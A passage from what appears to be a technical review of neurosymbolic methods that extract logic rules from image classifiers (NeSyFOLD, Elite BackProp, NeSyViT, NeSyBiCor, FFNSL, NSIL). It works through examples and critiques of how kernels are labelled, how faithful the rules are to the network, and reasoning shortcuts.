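where p · n measures how similar the two are and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose p has a carton component of 0.6 and a cat component of 0.8, while n is pure cat. Without the correction, "cat" is the better match. Here p · n is 0.8, so with γ = 0.5 the cat component falls to 0.4, and "carton" wins. If γ is too large, the subtraction may also remove part of the right concept.

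Bouanani and colleagues report more specific and more faithful names than earlier methods produced, including for units in a network that classifies skin lesions. But two of their three measures rely on images generated from the proposed name, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on generated images favour names that are too specific. The third measure, a correlation across real images, doesn't have this weakness.

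Naming NeSyFOLD's predicates this way would require choosing the pairs differently, with one image from each side of the kernel's threshold, because the threshold determines whether the predicate is true. The bed kernel has a mean norm of 10 but a threshold of 8.81, so without this change, an image with a norm of 8.9 could serve as an example of the kernel being inactive even though the predicate is true for it.

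Manual inspection is still an option because the rules mention few kernels. In their best case, Townsend and colleagues needed to look at only 33 of the 512 kernels in a layer of VGG16. They used the ten images that activated each kernel most strongly, but couldn't see a clear difference between several kernels that responded to forests. To make sense of a condition like "wall3, not wall2", a person could look beyond those ten images to others on which the first kernel is active and the second isn't, including some close to the thresholds.

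### Wrong names in rules that predict well

Renaming a kernel doesn't change the rules' predictions. Accuracy, fidelity and rule-set size would stay the same if someone shuffled the names at random, so good scores on these measures are no evidence that the names are right.

A wrong name misleads readers differently depending on whether the condition is negated. Suppose a kernel responds only to unmade beds but is named "bed". The rule "bedroom :- bed" seems to cover more rooms than it does, while "bathroom :- not bed" seems to cover fewer, because it also applies to rooms with a made bed.

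Wrong names can also lead to bad decisions. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that experts check the rules for bias and then change the training data. An expert who reads that forest roads depend on buildings might remove photographs with buildings in them, although the kernel may respond to foliage. Another suggestion is to classify new kinds of scene by writing rules with existing predicates, such as "beach :- sand, water". In that case, a wrong name affects predictions. If the "sand" kernel responds to any pale, smooth surface, the new rule may classify a swimming pool with a concrete edge as a beach.

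Exceptions are especially hard to check by reading the rules. In the rule "bedroom :- bed, not bathtub", the kernel labeled "bathtub" might respond to white tiles instead. Bathtubs and white tiles usually appear together in ordinary photographs, so the rule gives the right answers and seems sensible. (In systems that train a network through a set of rules, getting right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning is called a reasoning shortcut.) The wrong label would show up only if someone blurred the bathtub, left the tiles visible and found that the exception still applied.

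## Retraining the network to suit the rules

Ordinary training does not push kernels to be clearly on or off, and it lets one kernel serve many purposes. This is partly why NeSyFOLD needs so many rules. Several methods therefore retrain the network first, with an extra loss term that makes short rules fit better.

### A few kernels for each class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, tie each class to a small group of kernels, its elite. During training, they add up how strongly each kernel responds to the images of each class. The K kernels with the highest totals form the elite for that class. Any other kernel that responds to an image of the class adds to the loss:

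penalty = λ · Σ w · activation

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a kernel outside the elite, the weight w is its total for the class divided by the total of the weakest elite kernel. Elite kernels have a weight of 0. If K is 2 and four kernels have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "bedroom", the weights are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.1. The penalty is largest for kernels that only just missed the elite, which widens the gap between the elite and the rest. The ordinary classification loss keeps the elite kernels active. The formula only exempts them from the penalty, although Padalkar and colleagues describe the method as reinforcing them.

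A kernel can belong to the elite of several classes. In a network for road scenes, one kernel responded to trees, roads and cyclists before this training and only to trees afterwards. A kernel that responds to trees is useful for more than one kind of road.

Kasioumis and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict the network's outputs from its binarized kernels. On three kinds of road scene, the trees used 12 different kernels instead of 44, and fidelity rose from 82% to 90%. On six kinds of animal, they used 26 instead of 54, and fidelity rose from 58% to 73%. The networks also became slightly more accurate.

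Padalkar and colleagues applied the same training to NeSyFOLD, with K set to 5 for most tasks and 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. Over seven tasks, the average rule-set size fell from 120 to 36, while average fidelity rose from 0.78 to 0.80. Fidelity on the traffic signs rose from 0.75 to 0.85 but varied a lot between runs, and the average gain over the other tasks was less than 0.01. On eight further combinations of three road scenes, rule sets shrank by 41% to 73% and fidelity stayed the same or rose by up to 0.03. The training therefore seems to shrink the rule sets with little or no loss of fidelity, but it does not clearly improve fidelity.

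Retraining the network with Elite BackProp removes most of the exceptions from the extracted rules. For kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, one published rule set from an ordinary network has 12 class rules and 14 abnormality predicates, nested up to four deep, with 60 conditions in all. After retraining, a rule set for the same rooms has eight class rules, one abnormality predicate and 11 conditions.

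The remaining exception, discussed earlier, blocks "kitchen" when bed1 is active and cabinet1 is not. Any image it blocks goes to the next rule, "bedroom :- bed1", which classifies it as a bedroom. The exception only determines how to classify images that activate both a cabinet kernel and a bed kernel. The other exceptions probably disappeared because, if one kernel is active on nearly all kitchens and little else, the kitchen rule covers too few false positives for the learner to build an exception from them.

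As Kasioumis and colleagues point out, training could in principle reduce the penalty without changing the network's outputs, by shrinking a kernel's activations and enlarging the weights that lead out of it. NeSyFOLD's facts would not change either, because its thresholds shrink in proportion to the activations. To prevent this, Kasioumis and colleagues recommend also penalizing large weights in the next layer, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary experiments.

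### Training kernels to be on or off

Elite BackProp reduces the number of kernels that matter, but their activations are still graded, so thresholding them discards information. To address this, Padalkar and colleagues assign K kernels to each class in their later work on class-specific filters. They give every kernel a target of 1 for images from any class it is assigned to and 0 for all other images. They then subtract the kernel's threshold from its norm, map the result to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and penalize its distance from the target.

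For the bed kernel with a threshold of 8.81, a norm of 12.4 becomes 0.97 and a norm of 8.9 becomes 0.52. If the target is 1, the losses are 0.03 and 0.65, so training mostly raises the norm that is near the threshold. Compared with NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp, this training raised accuracy by 9% on average and cut rule-set size by 53%. The rules came within 3% of the network's accuracy.

But the target depends only on the image's class. A kernel that met it perfectly would be active on every bedroom image and no others, whether or not the image showed a bed. A reader would then learn from the rule "bedroom if kernel 7 is active" that the network had recognized a bedroom, but not how. Padalkar and colleagues even allow the kernels for each class to be chosen at random, so a kernel may have had nothing to do with bedrooms before training.

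### NeSyViT and its three losses

Vision transformers cut an image into patches, exchange information between them through attention, and collect a summary in a special token. A final layer, the classification head, turns this summary into one score per class. The last layers of these networks have no kernels that respond to local patterns.

In *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta build NeSyViT by replacing the head with a layer of 128 units, each with an output between 0 and 1. After training, they round the outputs to 0 or 1 and give the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M, the rule learner that NeSyFOLD uses. They use three losses to prepare the units for this.

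The contrastive loss makes images of the same class produce similar outputs. For image i, it is the average, over all other images p of the same class in the training batch, of

−log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) )

Here z_i is the list of 128 outputs for image i, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all other images a in the batch. The product z_i · z_p measures how similar two images' outputs are, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5, image i is a bedroom, and the rest of the batch is one other bedroom and one bathroom. If image i has a similarity of 0.9 to the other bedroom and 0.1 to the bathroom, its loss is 0.18. If both similarities are 0.5, its loss is 0.69.

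The entropy loss pushes each output z towards 0 or 1, so that rounding changes little. For a single output it is

−(z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z))

This is 0 when z is exactly 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5.

The sparsity loss is the average of all the outputs, so minimising it tends to switch units off. On its own it would switch them all off, but the contrastive loss counteracts this because classes with identical outputs can't be told apart. The contrastive loss is the only one of the three losses that uses the class labels.

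Padalkar and Gupta compared NeSyViT with an ordinary vision transformer, averaging over five runs:

| Images | Classes | Accuracy, ordinary transformer | Accuracy, NeSyViT | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 91% | 98% | 5 |
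| Five kinds of room | 5 | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99% | 98% | 51 |

Extracting rules usually costs accuracy, so a gain of 18 percentage points on ten kinds of room needs an explanation.

### Rules or training loss

The two models differ in their final layer, their training loss, and whether rules or a classification head makes the decision. Padalkar and Gupta credit the losses with much of the improvement. They are probably right, because the rules receive only the rounded outputs of the 128 units and can't add information that the units lack. At most, the rules could help by ignoring noisy units.

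Putting an ordinary classifier on top of the retrained transformer's 128 units, in place of the rules, would show how much the rules contribute. If the classifier also reached about 94% on the ten rooms, the gain would be due to the training. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

For traffic signs, the contrastive loss had a weight of 4 and the other two losses had weights of only 0.001, yet NeSyViT needed just 51 conditions for 43 classes. At least on this task, using the contrastive loss to group images by class seems to have been nearly enough to produce short rules.

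Padalkar and Gupta also report no fidelity. NeSyViT has no classification head for the rules to imitate, so the natural comparison would be with the ordinary transformer. The accuracies on the ten rooms are 94% and 76%, so the rules' fidelity to the ordinary transformer there can be at most about 0.82. NeSyViT's rules describe the hybrid model rather than the ordinary transformer.

### What becomes of the exceptions

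With five kinds of room, the published rules have exactly one condition per class. None of the rule sets printed in the paper contains an abnormality predicate. The program for ten rooms has four conditions with a "not":

```
bedroom :- 14, not 83.
bathroom :- 81.
dining_room :- 122, not 97.
office :- 122.
living_room :- 43, not 45.
conference_room :- 43.
kitchen :- 41.
hotel_room :- 50.
home_office :- 14.
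waiting_room :- 83, not 5.
```

The order of the rules changes what these apparent defaults mean. An image reaches the "office" rule only if the "dining room" rule has failed, so if unit 122 is active at that point, unit 97 must be active too. Unit 122 without unit 97 therefore stands for a dining room, and the two together stand for an office. Units 43 and 45 separate living rooms from conference rooms in the same way, and units 14 and 83 separate bedrooms from home offices. Training has produced something like a code, in which each class has its own short pattern of active units. "Not 97" is part of the pattern for dining rooms, and there is little reason to read it as an exception for unusual cases.

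NeSyViT names units with NeSyFOLD's labelling algorithm, using maps of the transformer's attention instead of kernel activations. It labels units 14 and 83 "bed1" and "bed2", which gives the rules "home_office :- bed1" and "waiting_room :- bed2, not bathtub1". The kitchen rule becomes "kitchen :- floor1". Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some labels are misleading because units in a transformer often respond to several things at once. Of the three units in their main example, one consistently responds to beds and the other two respond to mixed features.

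That example is a rule set for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens. The paper prints two different rule sets for these classes, one in the main text and one in the appendix. In abbreviated form, the version in the text is:

```
bedroom :- bed1.
bathroom :- not refrigerator1.
kitchen :- refrigerator2.
```

The version in the appendix is:

```
bedroom :- not shower_screen1.
bathroom :- not refrigerator1.
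kitchen :- not bathtub1.
```

"refrigerator1" and "bathtub1" are short for names that list several objects, and "refrigerator1" may not be the same unit in both versions. The two rule sets probably come from different runs of the same experiment. If so, the same training on the same classes can produce a bedroom rule based on the presence of a bed in one run and on the lack of a shower screen in another.

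The first rule in the appendix and the network's accuracy are enough to show that the name "shower_screen1" is wrong. Kitchens rarely contain shower screens, so the rule, taken literally, would classify nearly all kitchens as bedrooms. But the average accuracy on these three rooms was 99%, with almost no variation between runs. The unit must therefore be active on nearly every kitchen as well as nearly every bathroom, and its real meaning is closer to "not a bedroom".

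### Retraining away from unwanted concepts

The methods so far change the network to get shorter rules. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) instead use the rules to decide how to change the network. Their system, NeSyBiCor, is meant to correct biases like that of a well-known classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the background.

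A person first reads the rules that NeSyFOLD extracts and lists undesired and desired concepts for each class. For "desert road", the undesired concepts are sky and building, and the desired ones are ground, sand and desert. NeSyBiCor then turns each concept into a list of numbers, as follows for sky:

1. Find the kernels with "sky" in their names that count in favour of "desert road" in the rules.
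2. For each of these kernels, take its feature maps on the ten images that activate it most, write each map out as a list of numbers, and average the ten lists.
3. Average the results over the kernels.

During retraining, a similarity loss compares every kernel's feature map on every image with these concept vectors:

loss = Σ_i Σ_j ( λ_B · Σ_b cos(r_ij, r_b) − λ_G · Σ_g cos(r_ij, r_g) )

Here r_ij is the feature map of kernel j on image i, r_b and r_g are the vectors of an undesired and a desired concept, and cos is cosine similarity. Padalkar and colleagues set λ_B to 0.05 and λ_G to 0.001, so avoiding undesired concepts has fifty times the weight of learning desired ones. They add this term to the usual classification loss.

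As the kernels change, the vectors become outdated. A network pushed away from blue sky might start to rely on dense clouds, which the original vector for sky doesn't capture. Every five epochs (passes through the training images), NeSyBiCor therefore extracts new rules from the partly retrained network, looks for kernels with the listed names and averages their vectors with the old ones. This also adds vectors for listed concepts that appear in the rules for the first time. If no kernel in the rules has a concept's name, the concept has no vector and the loss doesn't affect it.

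A concept vector comes from feature maps, so it depends on where in the image a kernel responds. Suppose a map has four positions, listed as top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. If the vector for sky is (1, 1, 0, 0), a kernel that responds to treetops might produce (2, 2, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with sky. The loss then penalizes the treetop kernel as much as a real sky kernel. It discourages kernels from responding where sky usually appears, which is only roughly the same as discouraging them from responding to sky.

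NeSyBiCor also depends on the kernels being named correctly. "Building" is an undesired concept for desert roads and forest roads, and NeSyFOLD's labelling has probably given that name to many kernels wrongly. NeSyBiCor could therefore train the network to rely less on foliage or sand while the user believed it was unlearning buildings.

### Whether the bias is gone

To measure the correction, Padalkar and colleagues extracted a new rule set from each retrained network. They then counted the share of classified training images whose path through the rules included a predicate named after an undesired concept:

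| Classes | Undesired share, before → after | Fidelity, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.66 → 0.47 | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.86 → 0.78 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.36 → 0.01 | 0.93 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.67 → 0.29 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
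| Desert road, street | 0.46 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Desert road, highway | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Average | 0.45 → 0.19 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.87 |

The average rule-set size also fell, from 29 to 10. Accuracy fell most for the three rooms, where the undesired concepts for kitchens included cabinets. Padalkar and colleagues warn that banning a concept the classes depend on can reduce accuracy, and cabinets may be such a concept.

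If the names are right, the fall from 0.45 to 0.19 is a real change in how the hybrid model's rules classify images, but it is weaker evidence about the network. NeSyFOLD both finds the unwanted kernels during retraining and counts them afterwards, so a kernel that it misnames or leaves out is missed both times. The corrected rule sets use between four and twelve different predicates on average, although the layer has 512 kernels, so a kernel that responds to sky could still affect the network's output without appearing in any rule. The lower fidelity makes this more of a concern, because the rules and the network now give different answers on about one test image in six.

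Shorter rules can also lower the count by themselves. Suppose each condition on an image's path has an 18% chance of carrying an undesired name. A path with three conditions then has a 45% chance of including at least one such name, while a path with one condition has an 18% chance. This difference nearly matches the reported fall, with no change in how common the undesired names are. The paper doesn't give path lengths, so this explanation isn't established, but the rule sets did shrink by about two thirds. Repeating the count after Elite BackProp would be a useful control, because that method shortens the rules without using a list of unwanted concepts.

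Altered images would test the network more directly. One could replace the sky in photographs of desert roads with a neutral colour and record how often the predicted class changes, before and after retraining. Altering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would show how much of the effect is due to the editing itself. If removing the sky often changed the original network's prediction but rarely the retrained network's, the correction would have worked, regardless of how the kernels were labelled. The test would also detect a network that still used sky through kernels outside the rules.

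Padalkar and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy on the current images could mean higher accuracy on images from other sources, since the network would rely less on accidental features of its training set. They didn't test this, though photographs of the same kinds of places from another collection would be enough.

### A better fit to a different network

Retraining makes a network easier to describe with short rules, but the rules then describe the retrained network, which may behave differently from the original even if its accuracy is similar. None of the papers on Elite BackProp, NeSyFOLD, NeSyViT or NeSyBiCor reports how often the original and retrained networks give the same answer, although measuring this would take only one more pass through the test images.

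This hardly matters to someone choosing a new classifier who is willing to use the hybrid model. They get a shorter rule set, often with no loss of accuracy, and the rules determine the model's final decision. But it matters a great deal to someone who has to explain a network already in use, such as a hospital that wants to know why its network misread a scan last year. Rules from a retrained copy can suggest what to look for, but the hospital still has to check the original network.

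## Neural classifiers as a source of facts for symbolic learners

NeSyFOLD and related methods take their facts from units inside a network and then have to work out what those units mean. Taking the facts from a network's outputs avoids this problem, because the outputs already have names. A network that recognizes playing cards, for example, can supply facts like "player 1 has the ten of hearts". A symbolic learner can then look for the rule that links the four cards in a trick to the player who won it. That rule describes the game but not how the network recognizes a card.

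### Learning a card game from pictures

Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, built a system that works this way. In one of their tasks, four players each play a card, and the highest card in player 1's suit wins. The training data consist of images of the cards and the number of the winner. FFNSL learns the rules in three steps:

1. A network trained beforehand on labelled cards gives each image a probability for each of the 52 cards. FFNSL keeps the most probable card and writes it down as a fact, such as card(1, 10, hearts).
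2. FFNSL takes the lowest of the four probabilities, W, as its confidence in the whole trick. It turns this into a penalty of 100 · W, rounded down, plus 1.
3. A rule learner called ILASP searches for the program with the lowest cost:

cost = number of atoms in the program + penalties of all the tricks it fails to explain

An atom is a single statement such as winner(X), with or without a "not". ILASP also receives the order of the ranks and a space of 96 possible rules to combine. FOLD-SE-M adds conditions one at a time and keeps each one, while ILASP searches the whole space for the optimal program.

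With clean images, FFNSL learned the right rules. Without some declarations, and with the name ab1 for the predicate that ILASP invented, they are:

```
winner(X) :- player(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- suit(1,S), suit(X,T), S != T.
ab1(X) :- suit(1,S), suit(Y,S), rank_higher(Y,X).
```

A player wins the trick unless their card is a different suit from player 1's or someone else has a higher card in player 1's suit. The rule is written as a default, but winning is not the typical outcome, since three of the four players lose each trick.

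The penalties determine what happens when the network misreads a card. Suppose there are three tricks. The first comes from Cunnington and colleagues, and the other two are made up:

| Trick | Cards as the network reads them | Winner | Lowest confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hearts, jack hearts, 4 clubs, 8 spades | 2 | 0.80 | 81 |
| B | 5 diamonds, 3 diamonds, queen spades, 8 clubs | 3 | 0.30 | 31 |
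| C | 9 clubs, 4 clubs, 6 clubs, ace hearts | 1 | 0.90 | 91 |

In trick B, player 3 really played the queen of diamonds. The correct program explains A and C but not B, because a queen of spades can't win a trick that starts with diamonds. A shorter program ignores suits and lets the highest card win:

```
winner(X) :- player(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- rank_higher(Y,X).
```

It explains A and B but not C. The correct program has 11 atoms and this one has 5, so their costs are:

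| Penalties | Correct program | Highest card wins |
|---|---|---|
| From the network's confidence | 11 + 31 = 42 | 5 + 91 = 96 |
| 10 for every trick | 11 + 10 = 21 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| From confidence, but with 0.98 for trick B | 11 + 99 = 110 | 5 + 91 = 96 |

In the first row, the correct program scores better, although it leaves trick B unexplained. The wrong program scores better if the penalties are equal or if the network is confident in its mistake.

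### Unfamiliar cards

Confident mistakes were common. Cunnington and colleagues trained the network on a standard deck and then used other decks in a growing share of the 104 training tricks. On cards from a Captain America deck, the network was right only 7% of the time, yet 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95.

Even so, FFNSL learned much better rules than a random forest or a neural network did from the same facts, as long as no more than 90% of the tricks used unfamiliar cards. The other methods needed a hundred times as many tricks to come close. Above 90%, the accuracy of FFNSL's rules stayed between about 70% and 100% with the Captain America deck and a similar Batman deck, partly because some misread tricks fit the correct rules by chance. However, in one run where every trick used the Batman deck, FFNSL learned the program in which the highest card wins.

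The pattern of a network's errors can matter more than their number. Cunnington and colleagues made a harder version of the Captain America deck by placing standard cards in the background. The network classified nearly 60% of these cards as kings, so the winner's card rarely appeared to rank higher than the others. When 95% of the tricks used this deck and all penalties were equal, the learner found the rule about ranks in only 24% of runs. A second network, designed to give more realistic confidence values, produced slightly more faulty examples but spread its errors over more ranks, and the learner found the rule in 72% of runs.

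Using confidence as the penalty made little difference with the ordinary network in the card game, because that network was confident about nearly everything. Confidence-based penalties helped more in a task that involved checking whether Sudoku grids were valid, where the unfamiliar images were rotated digits and the network's confidence varied more.

These accuracies are for the rules when given correct facts. The whole system's accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of unfamiliar cards in the test set. When that share passed about 80% with a harder version of the Batman deck, FFNSL did worse than methods that mostly guessed player 1, who won 38.6% of the tricks.

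Some faulty rules are easy to spot. After training only on rotated digits, FFNSL learned that a Sudoku grid is invalid if one block contains three different cells, a condition that every grid meets. Other faulty rules look sensible to a reader who doesn't already know the right answer. In a task with artificial data about crops, one rule learned from clean photographs predicted a poor yield for bacterial spot disease at location 18. After a colour shift in all the photographs, FFNSL instead linked the disease to a moderate yield at location 7.

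### Past cases as exceptions

Argumentation can produce exceptions without searching for rules. In one method, each past case is an argument for its outcome and attacks less specific cases that had a different outcome. Suppose the default outcome is "bedroom". One past image shows a bathtub and is labelled "bathroom", and another shows a bathtub and a pillow and is labelled "bedroom". The bathroom image attacks the default, and the bedroom image attacks the bathroom image.

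If a new image contains a bathtub and a lamp but no pillow, the second case is irrelevant, so the first defeats the default and the answer is "bathroom". If the image also contains a pillow, the second case defeats the first, and the answer is the default, "bedroom". FOLD-SE-M found the same nested exceptions in the twelve-image table.

*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to objects in images. The basic method is sensitive to recognition errors. A single past image in which the network wrongly detects a pillow can create an exception, whereas FFNSL can accept a penalty for leaving that image unexplained.

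### Rules for where a classifier fails

A symbolic learner can also produce rules about the network itself if the label records whether the network was right. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, use misclassified images as positive examples and correctly classified ones as negative examples. A slice is a group of inputs with shared attributes, and they look for slices on which the network does badly. One of their rules is:

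`hard(X) :- contains(X,V), utility_bike(V), north(V).`

A scene is hard for the network if it contains a utility bike facing north. One could use such rules as exceptions to a default of trusting the network:

`trust(X) :- not hard(X).`

Collevati and colleagues created the weaknesses on purpose so that they could check whether the rules found them. They generated 10,000 training scenes in which each of five kinds of vehicle made up only 0.05% of all vehicles. They also put similar-looking vehicles into different classes, for example utility bikes into "urban bicycle" and mountain bikes into "sports bicycle". With nine classes, four fell below the 95% recall they were aiming for. (Recall is the share of a class's vehicles that the network classifies correctly.) They then generated 500 new images for each weakness that the rules described and continued the training. The urban bicycles needed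 a second round:

| Class | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban bicycle | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Sports motorcycle | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| Specialized bus | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Offroad car | 92% | 98% | 97% |

On real photographs from ImageNet, one round raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%, although accuracy for vans fell from 88% to 85.75%.

Collevati and colleagues compared three rule learners. FOLD-R++, the predecessor of FOLD-SE, found the rare vehicle in all nine weak classes of the synthetic experiments and in three of the four weak ImageNet classes. FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP, found it in all four of the weak ImageNet classes but sometimes ran out of time on the synthetic scenes. Popper was the least successful, which they suggest may be because its rules had no negated conditions.

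The final rules summarize many runs. For urban bicycles, 98.7% of the learned rules included utility bikes, but only 35.5% included north and 34.2% included south. Both directions appear in the final rules because they passed the cut-off of one third. The evidence that utility bikes were the problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence about direction.

It is also unclear how much the rules contributed to the improvement on ImageNet. The new photographs brought each rare kind of vehicle up to 500 images, the same number as the other kinds. Anyone who counted the training images could have added the missing photographs without using the rules. The method would be more useful for a weakness that nobody had introduced deliberately.

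Using the rules to decide when to trust the network is harder. Applying the rule above requires knowing that the scene contains a utility bike, which the network fails to recognize. Collevati and colleagues took this information from the image generator for the synthetic scenes, and from GPT-4.1 descriptions that they corrected by hand for ImageNet. A deployed system would need a second, independent source of descriptions.

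Unlike the rules of the card game, these rules describe the original network, because the labels record whether the network classified each input correctly. But they only describe which inputs it gets wrong, and don't explain what happens inside the network when it mistakes a utility bike for a mountain bike.

### Learning the concepts and the rules together

FFNSL needs a network that somebody has already trained on labelled cards. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, drop this requirement. Their system, NSIL, trains the network and learns the rules at the same time, using only the final labels:

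1. The symbolic learner proposes a program that can produce every label. The network starts with random weights.
2. For each training example, NSIL lists all the combinations of concepts that would give the right label under the current program. Training raises the total probability that the network assigns to these combinations.
3. NSIL checks which labels the system gets wrong and how confident the network is, and updates the penalties for the symbolic learner.
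4. The learner finds a new program, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose the task is addition, and the images show a 2 and a 1 with the label 3. Under the correct program, the possible combinations are (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0). If the network gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05, their total is 0.60, and training pushes this total towards 1. The label 3 doesn't favour (2,1) over the other combinations, but images of 2s also appear in pairs with other sums, and these pairs narrow down which digit the images can represent.

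Cunnington and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a faulty program that gives 3 for (0,4), (1,2) and (2,3). The system gets 95% of the examples labelled 3 wrong, and (1,2) is the only one of these combinations that the network reads in them, with an average confidence of 75%. NSIL then sets a penalty of 75 for any new program that doesn't give 3 for (1,2). It also divides the 95 by three to set a penalty of about 32 each for giving 3 for (0,4) and for (2,3). These penalties push the learner to keep (1,2), the correct sum, and drop the other two.

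In another task, the label is the second digit if the first digit is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. NSIL learned this program:

```
result(A,B,C) :- even(A), C = B.
result(A,B,C) :- not even(A), plus_nine(B,C).
```

In the even-or-odd task, the network recognized 98.6% of single digits after training on 24,000 pairs and 96.2% after training on 5% of them. In the addition task, the same reduction lowered its accuracy from 98.9% to 89.1%. Cunnington and colleagues explain that labels in the even-or-odd task are more informative. Every label except 9 determines the second digit. For example, labels of 4 and 13 both mean that the second digit is 4, while a label of 9 means that it is 0 or 9. Since the same network classifies both images, what it learns from the second digit also helps it recognize the first.

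### Right answers from wrong concepts

Because the network is trained without labels for the digits in the images, it can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these reasoning shortcuts.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, give a particularly clear case. The input is two handwritten bits, and the rule gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network swaps the two digits and reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

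| Handwritten | As the network reads them | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every digit, but every answer is still right, so more training examples of the same kind wouldn't help. Bembenek and Murray call a model "output correct" on an input if its answer is right, and "symbol correct" if the concepts it passes to the rules are right. They show that for some rules, no amount of training on answers alone can guarantee symbol correctness, whatever the network or training method.

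A shortcut also makes the explanation wrong. If a network classifies a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, it still gets the right sum, but the explanation "4 + 4 = 8" doesn't match the picture. If addition is then replaced with subtraction, the system outputs 0 instead of −2.

Exceptions are especially vulnerable. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. During training, both lead to the same action, so the network can learn to report a red light whenever it sees either. The car stops correctly every time. Now suppose someone adds an exception for emergencies:

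`go :- emergency, not pedestrian.`

If the network labels a pedestrian only as a red light, "not pedestrian" evaluates to true and the car drives on. The training data did not reveal the problem because no earlier rule had depended on the difference between the two concepts.

### When the intended concepts can be recovered

For simple cases, one can check whether shortcuts are possible. Assume that the network reads every image of a digit d in the same way, and call this reading r(d). If the rule is f, the system gets every training example right when

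f(r(a), r(b)) = f(a, b)

for every pair of digits a and b in the training data. The answers guarantee the intended concepts only if r(d) = d is the sole solution.

Suppose the rule is addition, and 3s and 5s appear only in pairs with each other. The condition is then r(3) + r(5) = 8. Swapping the two digits satisfies it, and so does reading both as 4. Adding one pair of 3s with the label 6 removes every shortcut for these two digits, because 2 · r(3) = 6 gives r(3) = 3 and therefore r(5) = 5.

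Marconato and colleagues name four factors that determine whether a system can avoid shortcuts:

- **The rules.** Addition can distinguish digits that the rule for comparing two bits can't.
- **The coverage of the training data.** The pair of 3s made the difference above.
- **The kinds of network allowed.** With a separate network for each position, one could read the first 3 as 2 and the other could read the second as 4, and their sum would still be 6.
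- **The training loss.** One could, for example, also train the system to redraw each image from its concepts. This would discourage reading both 3 and 5 as 4, because a 4 would no longer reveal which digit to draw. It would not discourage swapping them, since a swap loses no information.

Learning the rules as well makes the problem harder. If the network swaps 3 and 5, the symbolic learner can compensate with a rule that treats a 3 as worth five and a 5 as worth three. The answers are then right for every pair of digits, so covering more pairs no longer helps. Without limits on the rules, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which name belongs to which digit.

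NSIL avoids this in the arithmetic tasks because Cunnington and colleagues give it relations such as addition and "plus nine", which fix how the digits behave as numbers. Its bias towards short programs also makes rules that compensate for a swap less likely. When they added subtraction, multiplication, division and eight more "plus" relations to the even-or-odd task, NSIL still found the expected program, but it took about 16 hours instead of 8 minutes. The new relations were all arithmetic, so this doesn't show that NSIL would recover the right concepts in a domain where nobody can supply such relations.

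In another NSIL experiment, a shortcut raised the accuracy of the final answers. The network classifies images that stand for the elements of several small sets, and the system must decide whether at most two elements are enough to include one from every set. A second version adds an exception that makes the answer no whenever there are three or more sets and any of them contains element 1. When the images showed clothes, the network recognized 89.7% of elements in the first version and 89.4% in the second, but the share of correct final answers rose from 87.5% to 95.4%. Cunnington and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shortcut. With three sets, the system answers no if the network classifies any image as element 1, and when no is correct, it doesn't matter whether that image was misclassified.

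### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the example with two bits, one labelled image of a 1 rules out the swap if the network classifies all 1s the same way. With more concepts, labels are most useful for those that the rules treat alike. A labelled 7, for example, does not help separate 3 from 5.

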